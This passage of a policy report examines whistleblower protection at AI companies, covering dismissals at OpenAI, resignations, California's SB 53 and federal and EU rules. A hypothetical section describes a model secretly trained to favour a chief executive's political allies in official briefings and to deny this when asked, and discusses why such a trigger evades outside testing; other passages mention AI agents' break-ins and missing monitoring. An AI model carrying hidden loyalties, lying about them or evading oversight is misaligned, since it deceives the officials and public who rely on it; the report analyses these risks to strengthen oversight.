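It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers. Members of Congress called them "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers mostly describe themselves as doing their jobs, not as reporting wrongdoing. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, thought the law would probably not protect them even if they had been whistleblowing. He reads California law as protecting reports to the government or within the company, but not to private organisations. He added that this did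 not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts (Nolan).

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer, and none of the three appears to have sued.

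Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside auditors. On 12 September, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and in its reply to the letter OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The bigger loss, and one harder to observe, may be that after these dismissals cautious employees answer only the questions an assessor thinks to ask. Assessors depend on employees to explain what the documents mean and to mention what is missing from them.

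### Resignations, anonymous accounts and what they changed

Speaking out after resigning is safer than doing so while employed, because the company can no longer fire the critic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and publicly attacked its safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. Cheung and Shultz had no such public support from colleagues at Theranos.

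David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left soon afterwards and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought too dangerous for more capable AI. He wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup in nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its test systems and working more with outside testers.

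Some employees left earlier over narrower complaints. At least two reportedly left OpenAI because it had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. A researcher resigned in February 2026 over the risk that advertising in ChatGPT would manipulate users. Employees who resign can describe what they saw but lose access to what the company does next.

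Anonymous sources keep their access to the company, and although they can't force it to answer, they can tell people with more power what to ask. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that the Hugging Face breach looked from outside like a warning shot, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal quoted this in his letter and demanded a list of every such incident. OpenAI had also left the two employees' warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar, and lawmakers could point out the omission only because the *New York Times* reported the warnings.

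Staff pressure seems to have affected OpenAI's politics more than its treatment of individual critics. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions depended mainly on how fast its technology was advancing.

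Employees probably deserve some of the credit, because top researchers are scarce and can easily find other work. Near and Miceli argue that organisations retaliate less against people they cannot do without. If so, these researchers should be able to criticise their leaders more safely than a laboratory technician can. But OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in the same week that Brockman's change of plan became public. Scarce skills may give more protection to researchers who argue about policy than to those whom a company suspects of sharing its secrets.

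More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for international work on ways to pace AI development. Korbak and colleagues counted at least 394 OpenAI employees among them. The petition shows that many staff felt able to take a public position on this issue, at least in a large group. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would trust an internal channel with a complaint about a named executive, which they would usually have to make alone.

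Events were also putting pressure on the companies. After the agents' break-ins, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry. Around the start of October, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests. By the end of the month, it had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter. Months before the breach, the two employees who warned about monitoring had asked for much less than this pause.

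## Whether reporting rules for AI developers would fix the failures in these cases

Congress has passed whistleblower laws for railways, food processing and finance, but none for AI. Staff at AI developers rely mainly on California's laws, because most companies that build frontier models have their headquarters there, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

### Which staff and which reports the laws cover

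Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation and report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the section, which also forbids employers from punishing someone because they think that person may report something later. The protection applies even if making such reports is part of the employee's job, so a company can't argue that a safety researcher was only doing their work.

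The section does not cover dangers that break no law, and few laws yet govern what a developer may train a model to do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fills part of this gap. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their safety staff can report a breach of the act's rules for developers, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

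The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
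- escape the control of its developer or user.

Reports of a breach may turn out to be more useful. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so a company that breaks its promises also breaks the law. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring in 2026 would have struggled to show that $1 billion was at stake. But if OpenAI's framework had promised the monitoring they found missing, they could have reported the breach instead. A company can reduce its legal risk by making vaguer promises, although it must publish and justify any material change.

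SB 53's extra protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Section 1102.5 protects other staff who report breaches of the act, but not those who report dangers that break no law. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, and the maximum fine was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

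New York and Illinois have AI safety laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a deadline of 72 hours, rather than 15 days, for reporting an incident. For whistleblowers, the two states' general employment laws may matter more, because both already protect employees who report dangers that are not illegal. In Illinois, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An engineer in Chicago may therefore have broader protection than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco.

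Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection for reports about AI since August 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more people. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate against anyone who works for them and reports serious risks to the authorities. Unlike SB 53, the code counts harmful manipulation among those risks.

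U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors across the AI industry. They could report any breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could go to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. The bill would also forbid blacklisting, which would address bad references like those Wirecard gave Gill.

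Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first have to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, the deadline in the aviation law whose procedures the bill adopts. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but unless Congress changes the complaint rules, many people could lose their claims long before then, as many did under Sarbanes-Oxley.

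The bill is not yet law. Twenty-two groups have endorsed it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, paired whistleblower protections with a three-year limit on state rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which came later, seems to have left out the whistleblower protections, at least at first, according to *Congress moves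 at tech pace*.

### Reports that accuse the chief executive

SB 53 requires large developers to give their safety staff an anonymous internal channel:

1. The employee reports a danger or a breach in good faith.
2. The company updates the employee every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
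4. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

At Theranos, Tyler Shultz's complaint would have reached every director within about three months under a rule like this, instead of only his grandfather, though the directors might still have believed Holmes.

The exception for accused officers removes the company's duty to show them the report but doesn't forbid the company from doing so. The act also lets the company choose who investigates, so it would not have stopped Marsalek from taking over Project Tiger or Lay from choosing Vinson & Elkins. An investigator who reports to the chief executive has the same conflict of interest whether or not the chief executive has read the complaint.

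Companies' published policies have had similar gaps. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and promised a route to the board for reports about that executive. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 referred employees to a general policy on raising concerns, and set out no separate route of its own for complaints about senior leaders. Anthropic's policy was better on this point, but its route to the board was for reports about one executive, who was not necessarily the most powerful.

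*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that the board run the internal reporting channel, independently of executives and the company's lawyers, and that employees be able to write to the board directly. This would have helped at Wirecard, but it would help much less at a company controlled by its founder, where employees need someone outside the company to report to.

### Confidentiality terms and equity

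SB 53 bars developers from signing a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. The federal bill would make such terms unenforceable but wouldn't punish a company for writing them. SB 53 also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, through a notice at work or in writing every year.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this helps too late, after the employee has taken the risk. They cite a report by Congress's audit office, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter employees who don't know that no court would enforce them. The SEC can punish a company for imposing such an agreement, even if it silences no one. It brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, and one led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 has no equivalent, because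 its fines do not cover illegal contracts. An employee would probably have to sue, and someone too frightened to report is unlikely to do that.

The threat of losing equity is greater at AI companies than in most industries. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If such an engineer lost a year's pay and a court counted only the cash part as back pay, doubling it would give roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what the engineer would have earned without any retaliation. The doubling is supposed to compensate for the ordeal, but here it would only replace the lost equity. It would not cover shares earned in earlier years, which employees risked losing under OpenAI's exit terms. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the bill, naming the cancellation of equity as retaliation,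 would remove the doubt.

None of the American rules protects an employee who talks to a journalist, although the press was decisive or nearly so at Theranos and Wirecard and in the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms. Bullock and Arnold note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the federal bill would also leave out reports to watchdog groups. The bill might therefore not have helped Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him over what he told METR. International standards protect public disclosure when a danger is urgent or the authorities have persistently ignored it. Ganz and Koch do not recommend such protection for the United States because it has no precedent there. The lack of precedent is a reason to expect opposition, but it doesn't show that the idea is bad.

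### Whether a regulator could check the report

A regulator also has to test the reports it receives, which BaFin failed to do with Wirecard and the SEC failed to do with Madoff. SB 53 names California's attorney general as a recipient of reports but creates no inspectors. The attorney general can subpoena documents, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, but needs specialists to interpret training records. Ganz and Koch want agencies that receive AI reports to have such specialists or ready access to them. They also recommend deadlines like the EU's, which give an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond substantively.

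The EU is further ahead on checking, because its AI Office can seek access to a company's models and run its own evaluations. The code of practice also requires outside evaluations of most new frontier models before release. It recommends allowing at least 20 working days for these evaluations. Evaluators may need the training data, the model's written reasoning and versions of the model with few safeguards.

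*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. But the companies would still pay their auditors, as Enron and Wirecard did. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest current proposal, but most of its measures would not apply for 18 months.

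### An engineer discovers a secret political model

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco who maintains a large AI company's training systems finds a training run that is missing from the company's register. Its data contain thousands of examples that teach the model to favour the chief executive's political allies when it drafts briefings for government officials, and to deny this if asked. Two researchers ran the training on the chief executive's instructions. The company will release the model in six weeks.

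| Rule | Covers the engineer? | Covers the conduct? | Permitted outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, because the job is not about safety risks | Only if it breaches the company's framework or the act's other duties | Attorney general, federal authorities |
| Section 1102.5 | Yes | Only if the engineer reasonably believes it breaks some law | Government and law-enforcement agencies |
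| EU code of practice | Yes, if the company has signed, but probably with no right to sue | Probably, as harmful manipulation | European authorities |
| Proposed federal act | Yes | Probably, if it endangers national security or public safety | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not fit this conduct well. The model is obeying the head of the company, so it has not escaped its developer's control. Officials who use it don't know whose interests it serves, so a lawyer could argue that it has escaped *their* control. But the lawyer would still have to connect biased briefings to 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Gaining control of a government's decisions might do far more harm than a large cyberattack without meeting that test.

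A breach of the act would be easier to argue. SB 53 requires a company to publish a new model's intended uses when it releases the model, and this company's list will presumably leave out promoting the chief executive's allies. The company does not have to publish the list for another six weeks, so it has not broken this rule yet. The engineer would have a stronger case under the framework, which must describe how the company prevents unauthorised changes to unreleased models, including by insiders. If the framework commits staff to registering and reviewing every training run, somebody has already broken it, though perhaps not if the chief executive has authority to approve exceptions.

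Other laws might apply. A company that sells a model as politically neutral may be deceiving its customers, and secretly using its resources to help a candidate may break campaign-finance law. The engineer does not have to prove either claim, because section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe it. But judging whether they have reasonable cause is hard for someone with no legal training, who could lose their job if a judge later finds the belief unreasonable.

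Within the company, the engineer could tell a manager, who ultimately answers to the chief executive. A report through the anonymous channel might reach the other directors, but SB 53 guarantees that channel only to safety staff. The company only has to share reports with directors once a quarter, and it could release the model before then. The engineer may not stay anonymous for long either. If only five people had access to the files, the chief executive would have five suspects, and a record of who opened the files might identify the engineer at once.

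A lawyer would probably be the best first contact. A 2016 federal law lets an employee disclose trade secrets in confidence to an attorney or a government official, without risking prosecution or a lawsuit, if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. LawAI points out that this immunity does not cover dangers that break no law. The engineer therefore needs to name a plausible violation before showing anyone the training data, even where a whistleblower law would protect a report of the danger. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill would protect reports of such dangers against retaliation, but its text does not mention trade-secret immunity.

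### What investigators could check

Some of the evidence about Theranos, Wirecard and Boeing was outside the companies' control. Theranos's patients could have their blood tested elsewhere, a Philippine bank could confirm whether Wirecard was a customer, and the two 737 MAX crashes produced flight data regardless of Boeing's wishes. At an AI company, a chief executive accused of wrongdoing may control every copy of the evidence.

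Testing the released model from outside might not reveal much. Suppose the bias appears in only one in every 10,000 ordinary requests, because it depends on who is asking and about what. An evaluator who tries 5,000 ordinary requests has only about a 39 per cent chance of seeing it even once:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000}\approx 0.39$$

A single slanted answer would also look like an ordinary mistake. If the engineer says which requests trigger the bias, an evaluator could find it in an afternoon by sending pairs of requests that differ only in the politician's name. Insiders are therefore more valuable here than they were at Wirecard, where reporters could telephone supposed customers without knowing exactly how the fraud worked.

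Even a clear pattern would not prove who caused it, because models pick up political leanings from their training data by accident. Investigators would need the examples used in the secret run, the instructions to the two researchers, and a copy of the model from before the run to compare with the later one. Somebody could delete or alter all of these. A cloud provider that rents computing power to the company might be the closest equivalent to Wirecard's bank, since its bills would show the computing time used by an unregistered run. A company with its own data centres would have no such outside record.

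As a partial remedy, developers could deposit a digital fingerprint of each model and its training records with an outside body. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Investigators could use it to check whether anyone had altered the records since the deposit, and it would not expose trade secrets because it reveals nothing about the file's contents. Fingerprints would not reveal a training run that nobody registered, so investigators would also need records of computing use.

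Very few people at an AI developer may know enough to report a problem. Hundreds of people could notice a disorderly aircraft factory, but a handful could train a secret model, and even fewer may be needed as AI does more of the work. If all of them are loyal to the chief executive, better whistleblower laws won't help, and random inspections would have to find the problem instead. Random inspections also help hide the identity of anyone who does report.

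There is also less time to act on a warning about an AI model. KPMG took six months to report that it could not find Wirecard's money, and the damage in that period was mainly to investors. A biased model could influence thousands of official decisions within weeks of release, and withdrawing it would not reverse them. SB 53 lets a court quickly restore a covered employee's job while the case continues, which is much better than the seven years Barnett spent without a ruling, but restoring the engineer's job doesn't delay the release. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the act passed.

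### Objections to stronger protection

LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company steal a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its engineers. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help terrorists or hostile governments reproduce it. These are good reasons not to protect someone who posts a model online, but much weaker reasons to restrict confidential reports to a regulator. SB 53 exempts those reports from public-records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and national security before passing them on. The federal bill would also let an employee go to any member of Congress, but it has no rules for how members should handle what they receive. A designated office with secure systems, which LawAI recommends, would carry less risk of leaks.

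Mistaken reports are the harder problem. The engineer could be wrong about the secret run, since researchers sometimes train models with hidden aims to test whether others can detect them. Watkins got some facts wrong about Enron, and Sutskever had not checked parts of his memo about Altman. If the law protected only correct reports, cautious people would stay silent until they had proof, which usually means until somebody else had investigated. Protecting reports based on a reasonable belief seems a better compromise, provided the recipient checks the claim before acting on it. If the run might be a research exercise, the recipient could ask the head of research for the project's approval and plan. But if the head of research is one of the suspects, the question would warn them.

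Ganz and Koch also propose treating any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This would help an employee who cannot see the company's internal messages. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could also file a report to gain this protection, although the company could rebut the claim with earlier performance records. Ganz and Koch also want fines to depend on revenue. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.02 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year, which is unlikely to deter it. They would also let foreign employees stay in the country during a dispute, which addresses a more immediate fear, because losing a job can also mean losing a visa.

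Not all companies oppose whistleblower protection. According to the California Assembly's analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53, two industry groups opposed it, and three others wanted changes. Those positions concerned the whole bill, so they are weak evidence of views on its whistleblower rules. By mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen hardly any public opposition to the federal bill.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports that AI companies' safety staff make under SB 53. A low number of reports would not prove that little is wrong at those companies.
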